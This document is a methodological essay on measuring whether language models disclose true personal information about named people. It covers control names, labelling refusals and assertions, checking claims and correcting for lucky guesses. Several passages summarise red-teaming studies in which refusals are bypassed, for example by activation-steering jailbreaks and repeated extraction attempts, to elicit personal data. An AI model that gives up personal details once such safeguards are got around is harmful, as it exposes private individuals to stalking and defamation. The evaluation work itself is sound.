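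To build a better-matched set, researchers could combine first names and surnames from the same country and generation, then check that nobody with a public profile has the full name. Voter registers are one source of names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) started from a data set of more than 136,000 American first names and kept the 20 most distinctively male and 20 most distinctively female names in each of five ethnic groups. Highly distinctive names suit a study of stereotypes, but in a privacy test a control name should signal gender and origin about as strongly as the real name does.

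The evaluator should also check that the model associates each name with the intended demographic group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had models rate 80 names for ethnicity, gender, age and class, and compared their ratings with human participants' ratings. Agreement was generally best for gender. One Dutch model's ethnicity ratings had a strong negative correlation with the human ones (−0.71). *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) did not check its 36 ChatGPT-generated names this way and lists that as a limitation. It also had only three names for each combination of gender and origin, so one odd name could shift a group's result considerably.

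Familiarity is harder to match. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), two commercial models rated typically Black American names as the least familiar, so a comparison by ethnicity was partly a comparison by familiarity. Familiarity matters here because a half-recognised name may stop a model from admitting ignorance. Names also differ in how models split them. A model may process "Emily" as one unit and "Emilee" as two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), Nayeem and Rafiei examined 12 text-splitting systems and found that only 4,052 of nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register were a single unit in all of them. Even among names matched for group, frequency and length, single-unit and split names differed in the models' internal associations. Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that the splitting causes these differences, but an evaluator can easily match names on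 it as well.

The rest of the question needs to match too, except that the control dentist needs a different town of similar size. Varnholt is the only dentist in her town, so a question about "Antje Brockfeldt, the dentist" in the same town would still point to Varnholt, and the model might answer with Varnholt's back problem. If the chatbot can search the web, the evaluator should also run the controls with search switched off, because a search for someone who doesn't exist can return a real person with a similar name.

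### What GPT-4o got right about 303 Europeans

Staufer and Morehouse chose 50 features from Wikidata, ranging from eye colour to criminal convictions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere Command A and three small open models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Each model completed short statements about a person in up to five wordings. They ran the test for 100 public figures per feature and for the 100 nonexistent names. They recorded how strongly the answers converged on one value, which they call confidence.

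Confidence was higher for public figures than for nonexistent people in all eight models, so the method picks up something about real individuals. But the models also converged on wrong answers, such as "+1" for a phone number. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that discusses the same data, reports that this was most evident for the nonexistent names. The exception was Ministral 8B, which had near-zero confidence for those names. The original paper suggests that this reflects a built-in safeguard against hallucination, while the follow-up says only that the model's outputs were spread almost evenly. Low confidence here is not the same as abstention, because a model that invents a different answer each time would produce the same result.

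Of the 458 participants in the user studies, 155 only took a survey about their expectations and concerns. The other 303, from 19 EU countries, entered their names, picked three features each, supplied the true answers and judged GPT-4o's guesses. They rated 45 percent of its top guesses as correct overall, and at least 60 percent for eleven of the features. The right-hand column below lists cues that could produce a correct answer without any information about the person. Staufer and Morehouse discuss some of these cues but did not test them feature by feature.

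| Feature | Correct top guesses | What a guess could rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 101 of 107 (94%) | First name |
| Number of people killed | 7 of 8 (88%) | Almost everyone's answer is zero |
| Sexual orientation | 51 of 61 (84%) | The most common answer |
| Native language | 43 of 56 (77%) | Name |
| Eye colour | 39 of 54 (72%) | Few options, and the name hints at a region |
| Hair colour | 31 of 43 (72%) | Few options, and the name hints at a region |
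| Facial hair | 10 of 14 (71%) | Few options, and the first name suggests sex |
| Awards received | 2 of 3 (67%) | Unclear, with only three people |
| Languages spoken | 19 of 30 (63%) | Name; all participants also had to speak English |
| Country of citizenship | 18 of 29 (62%) | Name |
| Place of education | 6 of 10 (60%) | Perhaps a large university in the likely country |

A model can guess gender, native language, languages spoken and citizenship fairly directly from a name. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background rated 50.3 percent of guesses correct, against 28.4 percent for those who thought it did not. Gender alone accounted for almost a quarter of the correct answers. The overall 45 percent therefore depends heavily on what people chose to ask, and would have been much lower if more had asked about their height (0 of 47 correct) or occupation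 (2 of 30). Most of those who asked about their occupation said it could be found online.

GPT-4o did much better on celebrities than on other people when asked for relatives' names, which are hard to guess. For public figures, its precision, the share of its selected answers that matched a known fact, was 0.62 for the mother's name and 0.54 for the father's. For participants, it got one parent's name right in 18 attempts. The two groups were close on sexual orientation, which it could guess, with 0.88 for public figures and 84 percent for participants. The measures differ because software marked the answers about public figures and participants marked their own, but this is unlikely to explain the large gap on parents' names.

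The gap appears even larger for dates of birth, with a precision of 0.83 for public figures and 2 correct guesses out of 45 for participants, but I would not rely on the 0.83.

The software used two tests to match answers, and one of them ignored numbers, so a wrong date in the right month could pass. The small Qwen3 4B did poorly overall but still scored 0.73 on dates of birth, and Grok-3 scored 0.91 on phone numbers.

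Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing can't explain everything, because GPT-4o was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes, which a model that always answered "brown" would miss. This is a fair point, but the prompts contained a hint. To make the test work with commercial models, they included the first two letters of each participant's true answer, alongside 20 random pairs of letters. The random pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl" for blue could come only from the participant's own answer. The ranking depended almost entirely on how often a value came up, and the correction for general expectations did not adjust that count. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, changing the number of random pairs made little difference, but every version kept the true letters, so it is unknown how much the hint helped.

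They also found that guesses were right 60.8 percent of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2 percent for other facts. Memorization could produce this gap, but so could the mix of questions, because gender makes up about a fifth of the answers about online facts and is easy to guess. According to the follow-up, a correct answer alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

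The audit has the least evidence on the questions that models usually refuse. Survey participants worried most about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions, but fewer than 3 percent of the tool's users chose to test their phone number or a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions right, but thirteen attempts are too few to show that such leaks are rare. The follow-up notes that people avoid sensitive features when harmless ones are available, so a future study might recruit volunteers specifically for the sensitive questions and pay them the same even if they withdraw.

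### Consent, storage and false claims

Before agreeing, a volunteer should know that the model may produce something false and upsetting, such as a made-up criminal conviction, and that the company running the model will receive their name. Staufer and Morehouse's list includes the names of spouses, children, siblings and godparents, and a participant can't consent for them. An evaluator can leave those questions out or ask those people for consent too. The Enron employees never consented, which is a reason to publish only counts from that corpus, not individual addresses.

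The audit's handling of data is a useful example. Participants had to promise not to look up anyone else. Their full answers stayed in their own browsers, and the researchers' server received only the name, the chosen feature and the two-letter fragments. It stored a participant number, the model's leading guesses and the feedback, but no names. The model provider still received the names and fragments, which participants had agreed to. Even two letters may reveal too much of a very sensitive fact, so an evaluator could send none and let the volunteer privately mark the answer as right or wrong.

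Data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping only what the purpose requires, conflicts with the need for evidence. The follow-up recommends exporting the prompts, model version and time of each test, because results change when the model changes. An evaluator can keep most of this by replacing the name in each stored prompt with a placeholder and keeping the list that links names to participant numbers in a separate encrypted file with a deletion date. Publishing results about very small groups requires care, since "one participant from Latvia asked about a prison" may be enough to identify someone.

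False claims need strict handling because they can be mistaken for facts. If a spreadsheet contains "Ilse Varnholt has hepatitis B" and somebody copies it without the column marked "false", that could start a rumour. It is safer to store "wrong diagnosis, infectious disease" next to a participant number, and to keep the exact wording only where the analysis needs it. Control names need the same care, because there may be a real Antje Brockfeldt with no public profile. An appendix that pairs her name with an invented fraud conviction would be a false claim about her, and once it is online, chatbots could find it by search and developers could train models on it.

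Volunteers may need the exact wording of the model's answers. In the audit, participants regarded only 4 percent of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72 percent of participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. An evaluator can offer each volunteer a private copy of the answers, with the date and model version, before deleting the original.

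## Labelling the answers and checking them against the facts

After collecting the answers, an evaluator has to determine how the model responded to each question and whether what it wrote about the person is true. The evaluator can identify a refusal by reading the answer, but needs outside evidence to check a diagnosis the model attributes to the person. Some evaluations combine the two steps into one label, such as "disclosure" or "factual", which makes the resulting figures hard to interpret, as two studies by a Huawei research group show. It is safer to label the behaviour first and check the facts afterwards.

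### Stage one: what the answer does

Four labels cover most answers.

| Label | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Declines because of a rule | "I can't share medical information about private individuals." |
| Abstains | States that it doesn't have the answer | "I have no information about a Dr Varnholt." |
| Hedges | Suggests an answer without committing to it | "As a dentist, she may well have back trouble." |
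| Asserts | States something specific about the person as fact | "Dr Varnholt has a slipped disc." |

An answer can need more than one label. "I can't discuss her health, but she closed the practice for a month after her back operation" both refuses and asserts. If the evaluator labels it only "refuses", the results will omit the claim about the operation. Every answer that contains a hedge or an assertion should go on to stage two. Hedges are included because a patient who reads that the dentist "may have hepatitis B" could stay away despite the hedge. The evaluator should still count hedges separately from assertions, since it is better for a model to mark its guesses as guesses than to state them as fact.

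Some answers contain no information about the person but explain where to find it. That could help a stalker, but there is no claim to check. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels such help separately and does not count it as a disclosure.

A year earlier, *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (Nakka, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used almost the same four labels: refused, unavailable, ambiguous and disclosed. A small judge model assigned them. Three people then relabelled 250 answers the judge had called refusals and 250 it had called disclosures. Their majority label matched the judge's for 98 percent of the refusals and 92.8 percent of the disclosures. So a judge model can do most of stage one when the answers are short and respond to one plain question. But the three people did not relabel any "unavailable" or "ambiguous"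 answers, where mistakes seem more likely, and they sometimes disagreed about hints and indirect statements.

### Refusals that make claims

In that study, researchers asked models about the sexual orientation of 863 public figures, chosen because the information was public. Two annotators had checked the list. Some refusals included the claim that the person "has not publicly disclosed" their orientation, which was false if the list was right.

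The phrase sounds discreet, but it is a factual claim, and an evaluator who labels the answer only as "refused" will miss it. A model may well produce the phrase because it is a common way to decline, whatever the facts about the person. It could lead a reader to think that somebody who has been open for years is hiding something.

A refusal can also reveal a fact. "I can't discuss her conviction" implies that she was convicted. The evaluator should therefore set aside the refusal itself and send anything else the reply states or implies about the person to stage two.

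### When automatic evaluators disagree

Stage one is much harder when the answers are long, evasive or garbled. For *PrivacyEvalClaw*, published in October 2026, Nakka's group wrote 25,000 prompts that asked for 70 kinds of personal information, from bank account numbers to medical records, about 50 people. Most of the names came from the Enron emails. Five open models responded to every prompt, producing 125,000 prompt-response pairs. The researchers then ran automatic evaluators on the pairs, using both general judge models and *guard models*, which developers train to flag unsafe text. Nobody labelled all 125,000 pairs by hand, so the full set shows only how much the evaluators differed. They differed widely, both on individual answers and in how many answers they labelled safe.

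Some of the disagreement came from errors. One answer was a harmless phrase in coded form, but several evaluators hallucinated a tax number in it, and one gave the digits as 123456789. Other disagreements were about definitions. When an answer gave a loan number as "[REDACTED]", some guard models passed it because it contained no number, and others flagged it because the answering model had complied with the request.

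People labelled a sample of 350 answers, 218 as disclosures and 132 as non-disclosures. The table compares the automatic labels with theirs. The first row is calculated for a hypothetical evaluator that labels every answer a disclosure.

| Evaluator | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always "disclosure" | 62% | 0 |
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% | −0.022 |
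| Best single guard model | 69.21% | 0.343 |
| Majority vote of five judge models | 70.36% | 0.336 |
| Best single judge model | 80.34% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, running on Qwen3.5-27B | 81.07% | 0.626 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw, running on Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.43% | 0.708 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two labellers would reach if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For the guard models' majority vote, chance agreement works out at about 52 percent, so the actual figure of 50.69 percent is slightly worse than chance. Taking a vote among evaluators doesn't help when many of them are answering a different question. Guard models look for harmful text of many kinds, and an answer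 full of hacking advice is unsafe even if it discloses nothing about anybody.

PrivacyEvalClaw is an agent, a language model that can call other programs. It consults guard models, decoders and detectors for details such as phone numbers, and examines the answer further when their results conflict. Its better version still differed from the human labels on about 51 of the 350 answers. The version running on Qwen3.5-27B cost about 2.6 cents per answer, against 0.2 cents for a single judgment without tools.

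It is hard to tell how much the tools contributed, because the agent also had longer instructions and a larger underlying model than the judge models did. Its instructions set out the labelling rules in detail, including a rule that invented values count, while the judges' instructions did not mention invented values. The comparison with human labels doesn't include the agent's underlying model working without tools, which would have separated these explanations. Nakka and colleagues did make that comparison in another test, where a further language model chose between the two evaluations. It preferred the agent's evaluation overall in 83 percent of cases. The agent's advantage was much smaller on the quality of the conclusion alone, where it won 47 percent, lost 27 percent and tied the rest. Its reasoning was easier to audit.

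### What a "disclosure" label measures

The paper's ethics section states that, to the authors' knowledge, the Enron emails did not contain the personal details the prompts asked for, which matters more than any of these scores. Yet people labelled 62 percent of the sampled answers as disclosures.

Most of those disclosures were presumably invented, though some of the details might have appeared elsewhere in the models' training data, and an answer could contain a true detail that nobody had asked for. The researchers did not check whether any of the 218 answers was true, so the sample does not show that any of them contained a leak.

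The human labels fit the agent's instructions not to "evaluate the origin or accuracy of disclosed information", so they were not careless. In one published example, an answer gave a man's bank account number as 1234567890 and placed him at "123 Street". The agent called this a disclosure, and the human label was the same.

A label of this kind measures compliance, meaning whether the model produced something in the form of personal information and attached it to a name. This is "asserts" in the scheme above. The label is useful because a developer can check whether a refusal held without knowing anybody's real account number, and different people can apply the rule consistently. But the 62 percent is a disclosure rate for one sample of answers from five open models, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the share of answers that leaked real information.

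### Stage two: one claim at a time

To check an assertion, the evaluator has to split it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out a workable sequence: select the sentences that contain something checkable, rewrite each so that it makes sense on its own, and then divide it into single claims. The rewriting turns "She had surgery for it" into "Ilse Varnholt had surgery for a slipped disc". Some sentences may contain no verifiable claim, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating everything as verifiable can unfairly penalise a model for examples and hypotheticals.

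*CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, splits a text into the smallest facts that can be true or false on their own. For claims about people, it helps to keep dates and places attached to their events, as in "had surgery in 2021", because "in 2021" means nothing by itself. The evaluator should also exclude claims that only repeat the question, since counting them would raise every score. A model asked about "Ilse Varnholt, the dentist" earns no credit for writing that she is a dentist.

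Suppose a model is pushed past a refusal and writes: "Dr Varnholt, a dentist, has a slipped disc and had surgery for it in 2021. She lives at 14 Lindenweg. In 2016 a court fined her for tax evasion. Her great-grandmother had a bad back too." Varnholt volunteered for the evaluation and is helping to check the answer.

| Claim | What the check finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She is a dentist | The question already said so | Not counted |
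| She has a slipped disc | Varnholt confirms it | True |
| She had surgery for it in 2021 | She has never had surgery | False |
| She lives at 14 Lindenweg | She moved out in 2023 | Outdated |
| A court fined her for tax evasion in 2016 | A newspaper names another Ilse Varnholt, an accountant in a different city | True of a namesake |
| Her great-grandmother had a bad back | Nobody in the family knows, and no record survives | Unverifiable |

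One of the five counted claims is true of Varnholt today, so the answer scores 20 percent. An evaluator who accepted any match with a record of an Ilse Varnholt, whatever its date, would give it 60 percent, or 80 percent if they also counted the uncertain claim about the great-grandmother as true. Labels for the whole answer are even cruder. This answer would pass if one true fact were enough to make it "factual", but fail under the rule in OpenAI's Wikidata test, where one wrong detail makes the whole response a hallucination. Varnholt could not learn from either result that the model had produced both her real diagnosis and somebody else's fine. True details can also make false ones more believable, as in ChatGPT's answer about the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen, which mixed facts about his family with invented crimes.

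### Old facts and other people's facts

An outdated address won't lead anyone to Varnholt now, but it is nearly as strong evidence as a current one that the model had information about her, because a model could hardly guess a street and house number. If the evaluator marks the address "false", the evaluator loses that evidence. Marking it "outdated" requires proof that the claim used to be true.

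Reference data go out of date as well. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests whether AI agents can identify something from clues and look up its properties. Human checkers disagreed on 38 of 159 items. Outdated reference data explained four of the disagreements, and ambiguous questions played a part in 15. Recording when each source was written and when it was checked makes such disputes easier to settle.

Namesakes cause a subtler error, because an answer can combine true claims about different people into a description that fits none of them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, had language models write biographies for 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so FActScore,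 which checks claims one by one, rates the paragraph 100 percent correct.

Chiang and Lee changed the method by grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the real person who best fitted each group, and checking the whole group against only that person's page. The scores of models that had mixed people up fell by 8 to 16 percent.

In a privacy evaluation the target is known from the start, so the evaluator can be stricter and check every claim against the target rather than the best match. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a study of how AI agents compile profiles of scholars, does this. Human reviewers checked every fact, and a fact counted only if it was true and explicitly tied to the target. If a claim fails that test, the evaluator can check whether it is true of a namesake. I'd reserve the label "true of a namesake" for specific claims where a source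 identifies the other person, since almost any ordinary claim is true of some Maria Schmidt. The label can also point to a second victim. If the accountant's fine was not public, the answer may have leaked her secret while defaming Varnholt.

### Claims that nobody can check

Evaluators often have no label for a claim like the one about the great-grandmother. The instructions in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tell a judge model to mark every factual line of a biography as true or false. A line is true if the subject's Wikipedia article supports every claim in it, and false if the article contradicts at least one. A claim that the article doesn't mention fits neither definition, but the judge has to choose. *CLATTER* has a neutral category for such claims but merges it with the contradicted ones under "not supported". That is reasonable when checking a summary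 against a document, because a summary shouldn't add anything. But many facts about a private person appear in no document, so an unsupported claim about them may still be true.

Merging "unverifiable" into "false" therefore hides leaks, probably including the worst ones, because the more private a fact is, the less likely an evaluator is to find a public source for it. If Varnholt's brother and every site that copied him had deleted the post about her back, a model could still reproduce it from memory, but an evaluator who relied on web searches would find nothing. Labelling the claim false would record a leak as a hallucination, even though nobody had shown that the model invented it.

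Merging "unverifiable" into "true" has the opposite effect. Little online contradicts invented details about private people, so an evaluator who accepts every detail that a search doesn't contradict will report fabrications as leaks.

When some claims can't be checked, it is more honest to report the share that are true as a range. If 150 of 1,000 claims are true, 450 are wrong in some way and 400 are unverifiable, then between 15 and 55 percent are true. A range that wide is a reason to recruit volunteers who can settle the open cases. Calling the unverifiable claims "hallucinations" doesn't help, because although the word covers unsupported statements as well as false ones, an evaluator who can't check a claim usually can't tell whether the model had support for it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps a middle label similar to "unverifiable", called "inconclusive", for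 claims in research reports written by AI.

### A judge that works from memory

The 2025 study by Nakka's group shows what can go wrong when a judge model does the checking. For three open models, the judge rated at least one answer as factual for about 80, 90 and 69 percent of the people the model ended up answering about. This way of counting favours high figures because each repeated attempt gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

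The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given only the question and the answer, so it relied on what it had retained from its own training. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose fact-checkers with web access for future work. Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini also drew up the original list of public figures. People checked the list, but the judge was still grading answers about people it had named.

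The labels add to the uncertainty because the judge could choose only "factual" or "hallucination" and was told to label unverifiable claims as hallucination. According to the paper, the judge also considered personal facts that the question hadn't asked for, so a correct detail about a marriage could help an answer count as factual.

The researchers then checked by hand some of the answers that the judge had labelled factual, stopping once they had verified ten for each model. They don't report how many answers they checked. Finding ten would have taken about eleven checks per model if the judge was right 95 percent of the time, and about a hundred if it was right 10 percent of the time. The thirty cases show that the models could produce true personal facts after a refusal failed, but we can't tell from them whether 80, 90 and 69 percent are anywhere near right.

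These were public figures. A judge without sources has more trouble checking answers about a private person. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how a judge that lacks a needed fact falls back on its prior expectations, which here are likely to resemble the ones that produced the answer. A judge with no information about Varnholt may mark a guess about her back as correct because it, too, associates dentists with back trouble.

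### Giving the judge sources

Web search helps a great deal where there is something to find. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small judge models decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. On PopQA, the set of questions about entities of varying popularity, the smallest judge could settle only 4 percent of one model's answers from memory if at most 20 percent of its verdicts could be wrong. When it could also search, it settled all of them. The search was part of a routine that suits this kind of work:

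1. The judge decides from memory, and the evaluator accepts the verdict if the judge's measured uncertainty is low enough.
2. Otherwise the judge searches the web and decides again, with a separate threshold for uncertainty.
3. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and a person takes over.

The evaluator sets both thresholds on a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong, so that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit. With a stricter limit, the judge leaves more cases open. The best of four judges settled only 19 percent of one model's PopQA answers with a limit of 5 percent errors, but all of them with a limit of 20 percent. These judges were small, and current models would presumably do better, but PopQA asks about entities that have Wikipedia pages. For private people, I would skip the first step and expect a person to have to review many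 cases.

When checking a claim about a private person, the evaluator should search for the name with an identifying detail, such as the profession and town. The query should leave out the allegation, because including it would send it to another company and might return only pages that match it. A source counts only if it clearly concerns the same person. Finding no record proves little unless the source searched should be complete. If a full register of licensed dentists doesn't list someone, that is good evidence that she isn't licensed, but a lack of news reports is poor evidence that she has no conviction.

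When the evaluator already has the true answer, perhaps from a volunteer, the judge only has to compare the model's answer with it. Even then, some judges rely on their own memory instead. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked thirteen models to grade strictly by the reference. On PopQA, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98 to 71 percent when the replacement was a random name or thing of the same type. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. The judges departed from the reference more often when the replacement was famous, and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

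A judge is unlikely to have learned anything about Varnholt that contradicts the reference. Such a conflict is more likely for a volunteer who shares a name with a celebrity, or for a public figure whose circumstances have recently changed. An evaluator can test whether the judge relies on the references by altering some of them, as Lee and colleagues did, and seeing whether the verdicts change to match.

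### Checking the judge against people

People also make mistakes when they check claims. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in research reports from their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 percent of the hidden claims right. The researchers then had AI agents submit evidence when they disagreed with an existing label, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9 percent. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the new procedure may not explain the whole gain. The claims were technical and some contained deliberately planted errors, which makes them harder than most questions about where somebody lives.

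An evaluator can use both techniques here. They can mix in claims whose truth is already established to measure how reliable the checkers are, and require a written reason and source for each label so that others can challenge it.

Human labels on a sample also make it possible to correct the judge's total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that goes back to medical screening:

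true share = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *p* is the share of claims that the judge marks as true, *a* is the share of true claims that it recognises as true, and *b* is the share of other claims that it correctly rejects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and that the judge recognises 90 percent of the true ones and rejects 80 percent of the rest. It will mark 90 true claims and 180 others as true, and so report 27 percent. The formula gives (0.27 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), which is 10 percent, the right answer.

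This kind of error matters most when few claims are true, as we should expect for private people. A judge that wrongly accepts 30 percent of untrue claims will report that 30 percent are true even if none are. Lee and colleagues calculate that with such a judge, it takes about 200 human-labelled examples to get a range of uncertainty less than ten percentage points wide, even when the judge has labelled a very large number of answers.

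The formula works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample as in the rest of the data. A judge checked on celebrities may do much worse on dentists, so the sample has to contain the same kinds of people and questions as the rest of the data. It also has to include claims that the judge rejected. The 2025 study checked only the claims its judge accepted, which can't show how many true claims the judge missed. For the five labels used here, the evaluator can apply the formula once to "true" against everything else and once to "false" against everything else, and report the unverifiable claims alongside the results.

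## Correcting for lucky guesses

Some of the claims an evaluator has labelled true may be lucky guesses rather than leaks. A single right answer seldom shows whether the model had the information. With many answers, the evaluator can estimate how many were leaks by working out how many the model would have got right by guessing.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether each of 1,000 volunteers takes prescription medicine every day, and the model gets 620 right. For each volunteer, the evaluator also asks about a matching control name and compares the reply with the volunteer's true answer. Half of these replies match, so the model's guess rate is 50 percent.

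### Known answers and lucky ones

Call the share of answers that the model knows *k*, and the guess rate *g*. The model gets all the known answers right, plus a share *g* of the others, so its accuracy *a* is

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

For the volunteers, that is (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.24. Of the 1,000 answers, 240 were leaked and 760 were guesses, half of them correct. Reporting that 62 percent of the answers were leaked would therefore overstate the leaks by a factor of about 2.6. Only 39 percent of the correct answers (240 of 620) were leaked, so a correct answer about a particular volunteer isn't enough to tell her that the model had her medical details.

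Like Cohen's kappa, the formula subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate of correct answers and divides the result by one minus the chance rate. It works only with the model's own guess rate. GPT-4o gave 17 answers about handedness and got one right, so using a guess rate of 0.9 from population statistics would give the absurd result that it knew −841 percent of them.

Each type of question also needs its own guess rate, including each of the 11 features (out of 50) on which GPT-4o reached 60 percent among European volunteers. The evaluator has to score abstentions the same way for real and invented people, for example by counting them as "not right" for both.

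### The margin of error

With 1,000 volunteers, the 95 percent margin of error on the 62 percent accuracy is about three percentage points. Dividing by 1 − *g* doubles that margin, so even if the evaluator knew the guess rate exactly, the number of known answers could range from about 180 to 300.

The guess rate is itself an estimate. If the evaluator measured it with *m* control questions and asked *n* real ones, the standard error of *k* is approximately

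√[ *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *g*))² × *g*(1 − *g*)/*m* ] / (1 − *g*)

and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 control questions, the range widens to between 160 and 320 known answers. With 100, it runs from 80 to 400, which is too wide to be much use. Control questions cost almost nothing compared with recruiting volunteers, so there is little excuse for asking only a few. (The expression treats the two sets of answers as independent. With matched pairs, it is better to resample the pairs many times and see how much *k* varies.)

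### When the formula fails

The formula uses one guess rate for everybody, but the chance that a guess is right can depend on the person's name. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever it has no information. Half of the volunteers have old-fashioned names, and 80 percent of them take medicine every day. The other half have modern names, and 20 percent of them take medicine every day. The average guess rate is 50 percent. If the 240 people the model has information about all have old-fashioned names, it will get 548 answers right in total, and the formula will give 96 instead of 240. If they all have modern names, it will get 692 right, and the formula will give 384. Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives 240 in both cases.

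Real models probably guess by group. Staufer notes that they often lump rarely mentioned people into clusters with little variety, which limits how well they can reconstruct details unique to one person. An evaluator should therefore look at how the default answers change with the age, gender and origin that a name suggests, and split the sample where those answers differ.

The formula can also mislead when the model has learned only part of a fact. Suppose there are 50 equally likely diagnoses, so that *g* is 0.02, and the model has learned that each of 1,000 people sees a physiotherapist. That narrows the choice to four diagnoses, and the model gets a quarter of them right. The formula gives a *k* of about 235, although the model had learned something about all 1,000 diagnoses and none of them in full. In such cases, *k* measures how far the model does better than random guessing, and publishing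 it as the number of people whose diagnosis leaked would be misleading.

The model can also have stored something false, such as a namesake's illness. The formula assumes that whatever the model has stored is correct, so it counts these cases as unlucky guesses. Finally, the model may answer when a name is half-recognised but abstain when it is invented. The controls will then show too few lucky guesses, and the estimate of *k* will be too high. The evaluator can check for this by comparing how often the model abstains for real and invented names. If the rates differ a lot, the evaluator can recalculate using only the questions the model answered, and report both results.

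### What repeated attempts do

Evaluators often put the same question to a model many times, in different wordings or settings, and count a person as exposed if any of the answers is right. If each attempt is an independent guess, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *g*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *g*)ⁿ

The last column of the table uses 66 attempts, the number of settings in the 2025 study by Nakka's group.

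| Guess rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 66 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (a street address in a town with 5,000) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 74% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 97% |
| 50% (a yes-or-no question) | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |

With 66 attempts per person, a model that has no information about anyone could "expose" about three quarters of the people in an evaluation, even if each guess had only a 2 percent chance of being right. A correct street address is still good evidence of a leak after that many attempts because it is so hard to guess, while a correct yes-or-no answer is worthless as evidence after ten.

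Real attempts are not independent. A model that associates dentists with back trouble may write "back trouble" all 66 times, and 66 identical guesses are no better than one. If the average guess rate is 2 percent because the model's fixed answer fits 2 percent of people, the share of people with at least one hit stays at 2 percent however often the evaluator asks. If half of the people have a guess rate of 4 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, the share after 66 attempts is 47 percent. The table's 74 percent applies only if everybody has the same independent 2 percent chance on each attempt.

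Assuming that attempts are independent can also underestimate how often a model guesses correctly by luck. If all the attempts take place in one conversation and the model never repeats a month, it will name the right birth month within twelve attempts even if it is only guessing. Twelve independent guesses would include the right month only 65 percent of the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*) studied repeated attempts at 100 harmful requests unrelated to personal data. As they made the model's choice of words more random, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. The single-attempt average is therefore a poor basis for predicting the result of 66 attempts. It is safer to run the control names through all 66 attempts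 and count how many get at least one hit.

### Does one true answer count as a breach?

A good argument for reporting the worst case is that somebody's phone number is just as usable if a chatbot produces it on the sixth attempt as on the first. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, noting that people can often verify phone and credit card numbers by other means. They define a passage as extractable if the probability that *n* attempts produce it at least once is at least *p*, and suggest a low *p* where even a small risk matters, as with personal data. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, uses the same calculation for independent attempts.

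Tests with a single attempt can miss a lot of the training data a model can reproduce. In one of Hayes's examples, a model had a 16.2 percent chance of reproducing a passage from its training data, so a user would need about six attempts on average. The usual test, in which the model always picks the most likely next word, never produced that passage. Across 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, that test extracted 1.3 percent from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated attempts could extract up to 9 percent.

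The worst case also needs a control, because a model given enough attempts might produce a passage by accident. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 emails from a spam collection that was not in its training data. Even after 500,000 attempts, it was likely to have reproduced only 0.3 percent of them (with *p* at 0.9), compared with 4.4 percent of the Enron passages. The control emails came from a different source and may have been harder to predict, but the gap is large enough that most of the Enron matches must be memorized text.

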